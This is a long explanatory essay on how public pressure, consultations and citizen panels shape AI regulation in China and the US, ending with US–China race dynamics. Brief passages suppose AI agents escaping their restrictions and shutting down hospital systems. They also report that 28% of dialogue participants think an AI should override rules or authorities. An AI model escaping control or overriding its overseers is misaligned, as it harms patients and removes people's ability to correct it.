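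Besides going to petition offices, people in most cities can complain by calling 12345. Beijing regularly ranks its neighborhood governments on how well they resolve these calls, so an unresolved complaint about a broken streetlight can hurt an official's evaluation. Most counties also have an online message board for complaints, and staff typically send summaries to the county's top officials. Chen and colleagues cite a 2013 survey of 29 provincial capitals in which about 10% of residents said they had made a complaint or suggestion to their local government. Of those, 54.8% said the government had helped resolve their problem.

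People can also sue. The Supreme People's Court can tell every judge in the country how to handle a type of dispute, although Chinese courts can't strike down a national law. Reporters can investigate companies, and sometimes local governments, if the subject doesn't offend the leadership.

The last route is to comment on a draft law or regulation. The legislature counted about 1.02 million comments from 425,000 people on its Civil Code, which it passed in 2020. Most AI rules come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which consults less openly. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) describes how one CAC bureau writes a draft with outside experts, sometimes more than a hundred. The CAC's other bureaus respond, then other ministries, before the public sees the text. Ministries review it again after the comment period. Because ordinary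 citizens comment so late in the process, they can probably change the wording more easily than the purpose.

### Requests to 2,103 county governments

Chen and colleagues tested what makes local officials respond. They posted a request for help on the message boards of 2,103 counties, in the name of an invented man. He wrote that he and his wife had lost their jobs, his mother was ill, his son was in school, and the local residents' committee had refused the family *dibao*, a minimum-income benefit.

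A randomly chosen quarter of the counties got only this request. The others got the request with one of three additions. In one version, the man mentioned that people around him had the same problem and might do something about it together. In another, he threatened to report the matter to higher officials. In the third, he described himself as a long-standing and loyal party member.

Of the counties that got the plain request, 32% replied, and 21% replied publicly. The table shows how much each addition to the request raised those rates, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

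| Addition to the request | Replies | Range | Publicly visible replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbors might act together | +10 points | 4 to 16 | Just over +10 points |
| Report to higher officials | +8 points | 2 to 14 | +5 points* |
| Loyal party member | +4 points* | −2 to 10 | +4 points* |

*Not statistically significant.

The hint of collective action raised the reply rate from about 32% to 42%. Chen and colleagues couldn't tell whether it worked better than the threat to complain to officials above the county, but it clearly led to more public replies. Officials may have replied publicly so that the neighbors would see the answer too.

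The experiment was large and carefully randomized, but it counted any personal reply as a response, even one that only asked for more information. The man was also requesting a benefit that national policy already provided. The experiment shows that pressure gets a county's attention, but asking for a change to national AI rules is very different from asking for an existing benefit.

### What censors remove

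The same fear of collective action affects what people may write online. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) tracked millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services, collected before censors could remove them, to see which ones disappeared. Censors were no more likely to remove harsh criticism of the state and its leaders than other posts. They removed posts that could lead people to act together, whether or not the posts criticized the government.

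Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media* reports that when police arrested the artist Ai Weiwei in April 2011, posts about him surged, and so did censorship. A similar surge of posts about the one-child policy, which mattered far more to most families, brought no such increase in censorship.

The three researchers couldn't fully explain why censors removed posts just by watching them disappear, so they also ran an experiment. They opened 200 accounts on 100 sites, wrote 1,200 posts, and randomly assigned different kinds of posts to the accounts, according to PDEL's *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China*. The results supported the first study. Censors removed posts about real protests and similar events even when the posts praised the government.

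*Consultation and Selective Censorship in China* (Gueorguiev and Malesky, 2019) found that many of the critical posts in the 2013 study's sample appeared while the government was asking for criticism of its policy proposals. Censors may therefore be less tolerant of criticism the government didn't ask for. Gueorguiev and Malesky think a more cautious version of the 2013 study's claim is right. That study's data are also more than a decade old, and controls on speech have tightened under Xi Jinping.

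If at least the cautious version is true, officials respond to people who might organize, while censors stop them from organizing. A grievance is probably most likely to get a response when a great many people share it and nobody leads them.

### Riders against the clock

By 2020, Meituan and Ele.me controlled about 98% of China's food-delivery market, and the industry had about 6 million riders. The companies' software assigned each order, picked the route and set the deadline. On September 8 of that year, *Renwu*, a magazine belonging to a state-owned publisher, published a six-month investigation titled "Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System".

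In an English translation published by Chuang (2020), a former Meituan station manager recalls that the time limit for a three-kilometer delivery fell from an hour in 2016 to 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 minutes in 2018. Riders kept up by speeding, running red lights and riding against traffic. Their fast times probably then led the software to set even shorter deadlines. In Shanghai in early 2017, accidents killed or injured a delivery rider about every two and a half days, according to The Next Web's *China orders its apps to stop sending orders to exhausted drivers*.

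The article got more than 3 million views on the social network Weibo within a month. Ele.me and Meituan both responded the day after it was published. Ele.me offered customers a button to give the rider five or ten more minutes. Meituan gave riders eight minutes of flexibility and also promised to develop Bluetooth helmets, Sixth Tone reported. An official at Shanghai's consumer-protection commission objected that Ele.me was making customers bear the delay, according to Yicai Global's *Labor Conditions Expose Prompts Ele.me to Let Clients Forgive Late Food Deliveries*. Most people saw both companies' changes as cosmetic, according to Caixin Global (2020).

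State media joined in, and a well-known television anchor told the platforms to treat riders as people, not machines. In July 2021 seven government agencies issued guidance telling the platforms to set deadlines with a "moderate" algorithm instead of the "strictest algorithm" and to keep riders' income above the minimum wage. A month later the CAC published its draft regulation on recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what people see online. Most of the draft was about news feeds and prices, but one clause was about workers.

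The final rules took effect on March 1, 2022. Article 20 requires companies that use algorithms to dispatch workers to protect those workers' pay and rest, and to improve the algorithms that set their orders, hours and rewards. The article is vague, and the penalties for breaking it are weak. According to DigiChina's translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), regulators may fine a company up to 100,000 yuan (about $16,000 at the time) for breaking certain articles, but Article 20 isn't one of them, so officials have to use other laws to punish violations.

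### What the rider case proves

Few cases in either country have such direct evidence that public anger changed a rule. Advisers who helped draft the regulation told Sheehan that it covered workers because of the *Renwu* article and the outcry. The clause on workers also had no obvious connection to the CAC's usual work of controlling online content.

People influenced the worker clause by expressing anger online a year before the formal consultation, rather than through the consultation itself. The public could comment on the draft until September 26, 2021, according to DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021), but the draft already included the clause. DigiChina's list of the main changes in the final version includes fake news, monopolies and protection for the elderly, but nothing about workers.

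| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The article caused public anger | Views, news coverage, company statements the next day | Documented |
| The anger led to the worker clause | Drafting advisers' accounts to Sheehan | Documented, but only through interviews |
| There would have been no clause without it | Timing, and the CAC's lack of interest in labor | Inferred |
| The rules changed the algorithms | Company filings and a manager's account | Partly documented, by the companies |
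| Riders became safer | Anecdotes, mostly discouraging | Unknown |

The third claim is the hardest to prove because the government already had other reasons to act. In late 2020 it began a campaign against its largest technology companies, which the party considered too independent. It stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Financial and later fined Meituan about $530 million for antitrust violations. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations*, think censors might have found the article too inflammatory a few years earlier. In December 2020 the party's Central Committee also put recommendation algorithms on a list of subjects for regulation. The outcry therefore added protections for workers to a regulation that was coming anyway.

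The evidence for the fourth claim comes from the companies themselves. Both filed descriptions of their algorithms with the CAC, and Meituan wrote that its software makes four estimates of the delivery time and shows customers the longest. An engineering manager at one of the companies told Sheehan in 2022 that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. These accounts are believable, but the companies had good reason to make the changes sound generous.

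The government did not give the same hearing to riders who organized. Reported strikes by riders rose from 10 in 2017 to at least 45 in 2019, and police often detained the leaders. In January 2021 an Ele.me rider set himself on fire over 5,000 yuan in unpaid wages, and police arrested a prominent labor organizer soon afterward. Sheehan considers this combination of responding to public complaints and detaining organizers typical of how the party handles social problems.

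### Six years later

Riders' problems continued after the 2022 rules. *中国外卖行业研究报告* ("Research report on China's food-delivery industry"), published in 2023 by the labor rights group China Labour Bulletin, concluded that policy couldn't keep up with the platforms' abuses and that the official unions were still making only token efforts. In September 2024 a rider in Hangzhou died after working 18-hour days.

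The party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, took up the issue themselves in 2026. The Next Web reports that their rules require platforms to pay at least the local minimum wage and to stop sending orders to workers who have reached a maximum number of hours. Companies must also negotiate over their algorithms if a union asks, but riders can't choose an independent union to negotiate for them. The government wants most of these measures in place by 2027.

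The labor ministry followed with 54 draft articles in October (Yicai Global, *China Proposes First Dedicated Rules to Protect Gig Workers, Regulate Platform Algorithms*, 2026). The rules are meant to secure minimum pay and rest and to curb arbitrary fines (Tang, *China Unveils First Nationwide Labor Rules to Protect Gig Economy Workers*, 2026). The public had until November 8 to comment (Global Times, *China seeks public comment for labor protection rules covering flexible workers*, 2026). Analysts doubt that officials will be able to enforce the rules well (CNA, *No easy gig*, 2026).

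In late July, delivery apps in parts of Suzhou began extending riders' deadlines by the time they spend at red lights, and the three largest platforms later promised to try this in Beijing, according to Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026). Xinhua's *超2500万人受益！平台劳动规则变了* ("More than 25 million benefit as platform labor rules change", 2026) reports that by November 10, 18 large delivery, trucking and ride-hailing platforms had signed agreements on work rules and algorithms. The agreements cover more than 25 million people, or about one in eight of China's 200 million platform workers. Xinhua is the state news agency and tends to report such changes favorably.

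Public anger explains these later rules less well than it explains the 2022 clause, because the government also has an economic motive. It wants households to spend more, and a rider earning 5,000 yuan a month has little to spend. Still, the red-light pause addresses a danger that *Renwu* described in 2020, which suggests that a good investigation can influence policy for years.

### Faces, driverless taxis, jobs and companions

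In 2019 Guo Bing, a law professor, sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou that had started requiring face scans from annual pass holders. In November 2020 a court awarded him 1,038 yuan and ordered the park to delete his facial data. In 2021 an appeals court also ordered the park to delete his fingerprints. Guo had wanted the courts to declare the face-scan rule invalid in general, but they never did.

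The case became famous as people were growing annoyed with face scans at apartment gates and shops. In July 2021 the Supreme People's Court told judges how to handle such disputes, including when building managers offer residents no other way in. National rules in force since June 2025 bar organizations from making a face scan the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would work. Guo probably helped speed up these changes, but legislators were already working on a privacy law when he sued. The rules also restrict businesses far more than the police, so the government gave up very little.

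**Driverless taxis.** Taxi drivers in Wuhan have had less success. In the summer of 2024, a local taxi company asked the transport authorities to limit Apollo Go, a cheap robotaxi service run by the technology company Baidu, because it was taking work from drivers. The complaint spread widely online. In 2025, the city responded by passing a law to promote autonomous vehicles. *新就业形态健康发展视域下平台劳动控制的政治经济学分析* (2026), a study of ride-hailing and taxi drivers in four cities by Liu, Zhang and Zhou, still lists replacement by technology among the pressures on drivers in Wuhan.

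A system failure seems to have influenced regulators more than the drivers' complaints did. On March 31, 2026, the failure stopped at least 100 Apollo Go cars in Wuhan traffic and stranded passengers. Regulators reportedly stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles afterward. They were responding to a safety problem, though, and did not address the drivers' claim that the cars would ruin their livelihoods even if the technology worked.

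**Workers replaced by AI.** Chinese arbitrators and courts have protected some individual workers. In a case that Beijing officials publicized in December 2025, a company had automated its collection of map data and dismissed a longtime employee. It argued that AI was a major change in circumstances, which can justify a dismissal. The arbitrators disagreed, saying that the company had chosen to adopt the technology and shouldn't pass the risk on to its staff. A Hangzhou court reasoned similarly in 2026 in the case of a man who had refused a pay cut from 25,000 to 15,000 yuan a month after AI took over his tasks.

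These rulings make it more expensive to fire people, but companies may still automate, and may dismiss workers if they follow the proper steps. The government took a similar approach to the layoffs of the 1990s, helping workers without stopping the layoffs. According to Asterisk, it opened re-employment centers, gave tax breaks to businesses that hired laid-off workers and in 1999 set up the minimum-income benefit that Chen and colleagues later used in their experiment. In January 2026 the labor ministry promised to issue a policy on AI and employment, which will probably offer similar help.

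**Companion chatbots.** In December 2025 the CAC published draft rules on AI services that imitate human personalities and build emotional relationships with users. The draft required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to have a human take over if a user talked about suicide. The final rules took effect on July 15, 2026.

No Chinese family seems to have campaigned for these rules as bereaved parents did in California. Chinese officials more likely responded to foreign cases, expert advice and their long-standing worry about minors online, so the rules are weak evidence of public influence. But they show that the government sometimes acts on an AI harm before a large domestic outcry.

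### The 2023 consultation on generative AI

The CAC published draft rules for chatbots and other generative AI on April 11, 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT launched, and took comments for a month. The final version was much easier on developers.

| Subject | April draft | Final rules, August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Providers must guarantee that it is true and accurate | Providers must take effective steps to improve it |
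| What the AI produces | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective steps to make it more accurate |
| Research not offered to the public | Not clearly exempt | Exempt |
| Prohibited output | Prevent it from recurring through retraining within three months | Correct the problem and report it, with no fixed deadline |

The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the draft's accuracy requirement a "potentially insurmountable hurdle" because chatbots generate false statements. Anyone who understood the technology could have made this objection, and academics and companies did so publicly. The CAC didn't publish the comments or name who sent them, so nobody outside the agency can count how many came from citizens.

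Nearly all the changes reduced the burden on companies, which suggests they didn't come from citizens worried about false information or fraud, who would hardly have asked for weaker accuracy rules. Other ministries probably also influenced the changes. The CAC issued the draft alone, but seven agencies signed the final version, including those responsible for economic planning, science and industry, which want Chinese AI to grow. Companies, scholars and these ministries all had reason to want the same changes, and there isn't enough public evidence to tell how much influence each had.

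Companies had shaped an earlier rule before it was drafted. In 2020, the research institute of the technology company Tencent published a report arguing that "deepfake" was an unfair name for all AI-generated media. It proposed "deep synthesis" instead, a term state media had never used. Less than two years later, the CAC put that term in the title of a regulation. Sheehan notes that this may have backfired on Tencent, because "deep synthesis" covered far more of its products than "deepfake" had.

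### Whether fear of catastrophe could follow the same path

The delivery riders had several advantages over people who worry about superintelligence. Accidents had already killed riders, and readers could meet other riders at their own front doors. Two unpopular companies were to blame, and both could fix part of the problem within a day. The government was already angry at those companies. Sheehan and Du conclude that journalists, academics and the public can influence Chinese technology rules when their goals fit the party's priorities or at least don't conflict with them.

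A demand to slow down advanced AI would conflict with one of the government's priorities, the rapid adoption of AI. The Wuhan drivers' complaint failed because it conflicted with the same priority, even though they had a visible grievance and an obvious remedy. People who fear human extinction would have a less visible grievance and a less obvious remedy.

Chinese policy on loss of control over AI has developed without pressure from public complaints. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must be able to press a "stop button" at critical moments. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared reckless competition in AI to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores. MIRI collected both statements, along with similar ones by Xi and senior scientists, none of which mentions complaints from the Chinese public.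 MIRI was looking for signs of willingness to cooperate, so it might have left such references out. A national standards committee also listed loss of human control in a safety framework in 2024, and the party journal *Qiushi* has since warned of risks to human survival. Experts and officials wrote all of this, probably with foreign research in mind.

Because the Cyberspace Administration of China depends on outside specialists, a few dozen scientists can put a danger on the agenda without frightening anyone. But they have no public anger to back them up if leaders decide that growth matters more. Safety policy that comes from experts may therefore last only as long as it does little to slow growth.

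One earlier case suggests that the Chinese public can also get a response to a danger that is still mostly in the future. In 2019, a hugely popular face-swapping app called Zao made people worry about privacy and fake videos. Two months later, the CAC issued rules that covered deepfakes, and an article on its website praised the agency for meeting the "urgent demands of the broad masses". But the rules were vague, and the party was already nervous about fake videos. People also had Zao on their phones and could see exactly what it did with a face.

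An accident in China could make catastrophic risk just as concrete. Suppose a Chinese company's AI agents escaped their restrictions and shut down hospital computers in Chengdu, and patients died. Relatives would demand answers, reporters would name the company, and regulators might issue rules within weeks, while censors removed any call to gather outside its offices. Judging by the riders and the Wuhan breakdown, those rules would be about AI agents in hospitals. For the leadership to go further and limit superintelligence, someone would have to persuade it that the accident was an early sign of something worse. Chinese scientists could make that argument if they had the research ready, as sociologists did when *Renwu* asked about the riders. One of them, Sun Ping, had studied riders since 2017, three years before the article appeared.

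## Citizen panels and public pressure across both countries

Most people who vote, protest or complain about AI have had little chance to study it. Several projects have given ordinary people time to learn about AI and discuss it before advising a government or a company. Their recommendations are mostly sensible, but no government is known to have changed a decision because of them, and it is unclear whether anyone in mainland China took part. Even if a far larger effort persuaded the United States to restrain AI, that might achieve little if China did not do the same.

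### How a citizens' assembly works

A citizens' assembly is a group of residents chosen by lottery who study an issue, deliberate and make recommendations. Organizers usually begin by mailing invitations to thousands of randomly selected households. For a 2024 assembly on youth homelessness in Deschutes County, Oregon, organizers mailed 12,750 letters to fill 30 seats, according to the MIT Center for Constructive Communication's *CCC and DemNext take the first step* (2024).

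Most people ignore the letter, so organizers hold a second draw among those who reply. Suppose 400 people reply and 240 of them are over 55, although that age group makes up only 35% of the county's adults. Drawing 30 names at random would produce about 18 people over 55. Organizers instead give that group 10 or 11 seats, and set similar quotas for gender, education and neighborhood. The quotas correct for age, but the panel still includes only people who wanted to come.

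The members then meet for several days. City of Burnaby's *OCP Burnaby Citizens Assembly Livable Resilient Neighbourhoods* (2026) describes the typical stages, using a Canadian assembly on city planning. Members spend seven or eight Saturdays learning, deliberating and writing recommendations, while an impartial committee advises on the design. Experts and the public comment on a draft before the members finish it.

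An assembly is meant to show what a cross-section of people would think after studying a question, whereas a poll measures what they think now, often after a few seconds' thought. But an assembly is far too small to measure opinion precisely. With 29 members, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points even with a perfectly random lottery.

An open consultation, which takes comments from anyone, can turn up expertise and good ideas, but it can't show how many people share those ideas. In Australia, Colombia and the United States, less than 1% of the population took part in official consultations on AI, and none of the three governments made much effort to get people involved. Even if 1% of Americans took part, those more than 3 million volunteers could represent the country less well than 1,000 people picked at random.

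### Twenty-nine residents of Snohomish County

The first American citizens' assembly on AI policy met in Snohomish County, north of Seattle, in May and June 2026. Reporters had found that city officials in the area were using ChatGPT to answer constituents' emails and draft policy, and two county councilmembers, Nate Nehring and Jared Mead, sponsored a resolution supporting the assembly. According to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), thousands of residents got letters, and the organizers chose a group that matched the county's population. Each member received $500, and the organizers provided childcare.

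Over three weekends and about 40 hours, the members questioned experts, reviewed a list of AI tools the county already used, and acted out scenes such as a heart-attack call to an AI phone operator that was slow to understand. They voted anonymously on their phones, and a recommendation needed 80% support to pass. Sanford (2026) reports in *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* that 35 of more than 50 proposals passed. Members wanted the county to tell residents when they are dealing with AI, to leave final decisions to humans, and to set up an oversight board that includes residents.

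A proposal that the county use AI to help employees but not to replace whole departments got 79%. If all 29 members voted, that was 23 votes, one short of passing.

The number of members is uncertain. Reporters counted 29, but the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* says that 40 residents started work in May. If 11 people dropped out, the remaining group may have been less balanced than the one the lottery selected.

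Members also complained about the limits on what they could discuss. Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school, said the facilitators kept steering people away from the environmental effects of data centers. She and a few others wrote recommendations on that subject on their own time, and the facilitators agreed to add them as an appendix. The facilitators had a reasonable defense, since the council had asked how the county should use AI. But the episode shows how much power whoever writes the question has over what a panel discusses, and nobody asked these residents about catastrophic risk either.

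The members presented their report on July 8. *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) covered the council's response. The council does not appear to have adopted any of the recommendations since. Mead had warned that he and his colleagues probably couldn't adopt them all, though he told Sanford he would be disappointed if they just filed them away. In November, he and Nehring were due to discuss the lessons at New America's online event *Assembling in the Age of AI*.

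### Open meetings in Utah and California

In the spring of 2026, Utah Common Ground, a project by a group of nonprofits, held meetings about AI that anyone could join online or at a public library. An organizer quoted in The Daily Universe's *Utah Common Ground leads public forums on AI policy making* calls the project an adaptation of citizens' assemblies, which she says can cost too much for small communities. But it is closer to an open consultation, because it doesn't select participants by lottery as citizens' assemblies do. The facilitator told one meeting, "We are not deciding policy today." In the project's online poll, 93% wanted stronger precautions for young people using AI, 90% wanted protection for workers threatened by automation, and 77% supported parental controls. The respondents volunteered, and few people would object to any of these ideas.

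California's program was bigger and had the governor's backing. Engaged California opened an online questionnaire about AI and work to every resident on May 7, 2026, and closed it on July 2. The plan was then to hold live discussions with a smaller group that reflected the state's workforce, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026). The lottery for this group apparently drew only from people who had signed up, so it could balance the mix of volunteers but not bring in anyone else.

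Engaged California's *What we heard* reports a total of over 2,700 people, or about one in 14,500 Californians. The results came out on October 13. Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the most support: making AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's use of resources, and setting rules for safe use.

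In May, before anyone knew the results, Newsom had ordered state agencies to use them in their work on AI and jobs. The October announcement said the results would "help guide policy decisions" and listed laws the state had already passed, such as SB 53, but it named no decision that had changed. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so it will mostly be up to his successor whether the results change any decisions.

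### Dialogues in seventy countries

The Collective Intelligence Project, an American nonprofit, reports in *Democracy and AI* that it ran six "global dialogues" about AI in 2025, with more than 10,000 participants in over 70 countries. *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025), written for the company that recruits the participants, describes rounds of 1,000 people. Six such rounds would total 6,000, so the larger figure may include other projects or a pilot.

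In each round, participants spend 30 minutes online answering open questions and voting on one another's answers, which software translates between seven languages. This format captures more detail than a poll but allows much less deliberation than 40 hours in a classroom. Surprisingly, 58% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their local elected representatives, and 28% agreed that an AI system should override rules or authorities if it calculates a better outcome.

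The recruiters set regional quotas in proportion to world population. In regions where participants were hard to reach, they accepted people from any country, first come, first served, so an East Asian quota could fill without anyone from mainland China. Neither Banks nor the project's own review reports whether anyone from mainland China took part.

The project says that Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used its findings to test their assumptions and plan their evaluations. This may well be true, but the project gives no example of a decision that its findings changed. It also counts Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft among its partners, so it has some reason to overstate its influence on AI companies.

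An earlier exercise led to the clearest traceable change, a small one that a company made voluntarily. In 2023 the project and Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results, and in 2024 it added a principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude models.

### Who would speak for China

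Two proposals would give the public a role in international talks. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, describe a permanent assembly that Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others backed at its launch in 2024. Patel and Wilson hoped it would start work on AI in early 2026, after beginning with climate change. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* proposes connecting local panels around the world to official meetings, including the new United Nations dialogue on AI governance and the 2027 AI summit in Geneva. Governments would create "docking points" where officials would have to consider what the panels say.

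If a global assembly gave out 100 seats by population, about 17 would go to people in China and 4 to Americans. Organizers would need the Chinese government's permission to recruit the 17 members from China, who might not feel free to criticize that government.

Chinese officials have used random selection, though. In 2005, officials in Zeguo, a township in Zhejiang province, asked about 235 randomly chosen residents to rank 30 public works projects, then funded the 12 ranked highest (Fishkin, He and colleagues, 2010, *Deliberative Democracy in an Unlikely Place*). So a Chinese panel had more effect on a government than any American panel on AI has had so far. But the officials chose which projects to list, and these were things like roads and sewage works. A city could convene a similar panel on AI in schools or hospitals much more easily than one on whether China should build superintelligence.

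In the summer of 2024, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv surveyed 45,135 adults in the United States, China and four other countries for *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*. Respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical agreements that varied at random in who wrote them, how many countries joined, what they covered and who enforced them. In the combined results, people preferred agreements with many members and some enforcement, and respondents across the countries preferred the United Nations to lead. This suggests that public opinion in the United States and China wouldn't be the main obstacle to an agreement, although, as with other polling in China, respondents there may not have answered candidly.

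### Why officials can ignore a panel

In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) admits that officials and companies saw many early panels on AI as "nice to have" and kept them apart from real decisions. Rose still thinks panels can produce better policy and restore trust, and cites Taiwan as an example. Trust in the government there rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 as the government adopted new ways of consulting people. But Taiwan also elected a different party in 2016 and handled the first year of the pandemic unusually well, so the consultations probably explain only part of the rise.

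Panels have mattered most when a government committed itself in advance. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion, parliament took up the report, and voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. Snohomish County promised only to take its assembly seriously. A council risks little by ignoring 29 people unless other residents hear about it and care, so a panel on AI also needs ordinary public pressure.

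### If only Americans press for restraint

Most of the public pressure to restrain advanced AI is American, or at least Western. Critics object that if the pressure works, the United States will slow down, China won't, and the same dangerous systems will come from China instead.

The table illustrates the logic with invented numbers that rate how good each outcome is for each government. The first number in each cell is for the United States and the second is for China.

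| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States gains a point by racing whatever China does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if China races. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if neither raced.

If American voters punish their government for racing, that lowers its payoff from racing by 2 points, to 2 if China restrains itself and −1 if China races. Restraint still gives the United States 3 or 0 in those same cases, so it restrains itself. Nobody punishes the Chinese government, so it races and gets 4. The American public gets the restraint it wanted, but the country's payoff falls from 1 to 0.

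Verification can change this. Suppose the two governments agree to restrain themselves, and each will start racing again if it catches the other cheating. A cheat gets 4 if it escapes notice but only 1 if it is caught. If *p* is the chance of being caught, cheating is worth on average:

4 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p* = 4 − 3*p*

Honest restraint is worth 3 points, so cheating is the worse choice once *p*, the chance of being caught, is above one-third. This threshold is low because of the payoffs assumed. If a government thinks that winning the race alone would bring lasting dominance worth 10 points, inspectors would have to catch cheating more than 78% of the time to deter it.

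Even with good inspections, each government will keep the agreement only if it expects the other to. If the chance of detection is 80%, a government that keeps the agreement while the other cheats gets an average payoff of 0.8, but it would get 1 by cheating too. An agreement that neither could break would solve this by ruling out the two outcomes in which one country races alone, leaving a choice between 3 each and 1 each. No court can bind the United States and China that firmly, so they would have to rely on inspections and the threat of racing again.

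The biggest disagreement is about the 4, the payoff for racing alone. People who expect superintelligence to escape whoever builds it think racing alone would be a disaster for the winner as well. If racing alone is worth only 2, each country does best by restraining itself as long as the other does, even without inspectors. People who expect AI to be a normal technology would keep the 4 or raise it. Persuading leaders that the danger is real can therefore do as much for an agreement as better inspections, and Chinese scientists could persuade their leaders without any pressure from the Chinese public.

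The table also makes restraint look all-or-nothing. A country six months ahead could spend two of them on safety testing and still be ahead.

### The case for the leader going first

An agreement can be easier to reach if the leading country shows restraint. A Chinese official who suspects that American talk of a slowdown is a trap has more reason to trust that talk once American companies have slowed down. The country that is behind also has less need to cut corners to catch up.

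There are precedents from the Cold War. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries held off. Within two months, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning such tests, which are easy to detect from a distance. In 1969 President Nixon unilaterally gave up biological weapons, and an international ban followed in 1972. But the 1972 treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history.

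Advanced AI probably falls between the two. Training the largest models takes huge data centers, which satellites can photograph and inspectors could visit. Inspectors would have a much harder time checking what the chips are doing, or noticing a better algorithm that needs fewer chips.

American campaigners can also avoid much of the problem by demanding action from both countries. ControlAI wants an international ban on superintelligence, and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for an international effort. The objection applies more strongly to a purely domestic pause or a local ban on data centers.

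### The nuclear freeze

The closest historical parallel is the nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s, which faced the same objection, that it would disarm only one side. The campaign had a good answer because its proposal applied equally to both. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms-control researcher, had called on the United States and the Soviet Union to jointly stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with verification.

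The campaign drew perhaps a million people to a march in New York on June 12, 1982. That fall, voters approved nuclear freeze measures in nine of the ten states that voted on them. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a nonbinding freeze resolution, but the Senate did not. In Western Europe, millions protested against new American missiles, but the United States deployed them anyway.

People in the Soviet Union had no comparable freedom to organize. The official Soviet Peace Committee supported government policy and mostly criticized the West. When a few people in Moscow founded the independent Group to Establish Trust in 1982, the authorities harassed and arrested its members and put one of its founders, Sergei Batovrin, in a psychiatric hospital.

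Scientists could work together across the divide more easily. They had been meeting at the Pugwash conferences since 1957, and in 1980 American and Soviet doctors founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. In 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put earthquake sensors near the main Soviet nuclear test site. Private American scientists then monitored the site, although the Soviet government had resisted foreign inspectors for decades. The following year, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated a class of missiles and let each side's inspectors visit the other's bases.

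Historians disagree about who deserves the credit. Wittner's *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003) gives much of it to the protesters, who made Reagan's early talk of fighting a nuclear war politically damaging. Knopf's *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) argues more narrowly that American protest helped push the administration back into arms talks. Gaddis's *The Cold War* (2005) emphasizes Reagan himself, who sincerely wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. The freeze never happened, and Reagan won 49 states in 1984 while opposing it.

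On the Soviet side, scientists have the strongest claim to have influenced policy. Evangelista (1999), in *Unarmed Forces*, argues that Soviet scientists with foreign contacts, such as the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, helped persuade Gorbachev to pause nuclear tests and accept monitoring. Power was so centralized that scientists had few ways to influence policy, but one who reached the right leader could change it quickly. Similar contacts had achieved much less under earlier leaders. Gorbachev also had a failing economy and badly wanted to spend less on weapons.

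So public pressure probably made American leaders more willing to negotiate, while scientists helped Soviet leaders see what they could safely accept. If AI followed this pattern, Americans could usefully press for an agreement without waiting for a mass movement in China. But the two cases differ in several ways:

- A nuclear missile is dangerous when someone fires it. An AI system might cause a disaster while its developers are still testing it, so waiting to ban its use could be too late.
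- The superpowers had roughly equal arsenals, so a freeze would have locked in a tie. A freeze on AI now would lock in an American lead, which China has little reason to accept.
- Governments owned the missiles and could count them. Private companies own most advanced AI, and anyone can copy software.
- Missiles earned no money. AI does, and Chinese leaders see it as a source of growth, where Gorbachev saw weapons as a drain.

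The second and fourth differences seem the most serious, because they mean China would need something in return for slowing down. American negotiators could offer more access to advanced chips, but many of the Americans who fear Chinese AI would hate that.

### Scientists, a Senate panel and two summits

Scientists from the two countries still meet. In March 2024, leading researchers at a meeting in Beijing agreed on several red lines for AI, including that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained exactly how that agreement came about. Expert influence is more plausible than public influence, because experts from Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution had been discussing military AI for five years by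 then.

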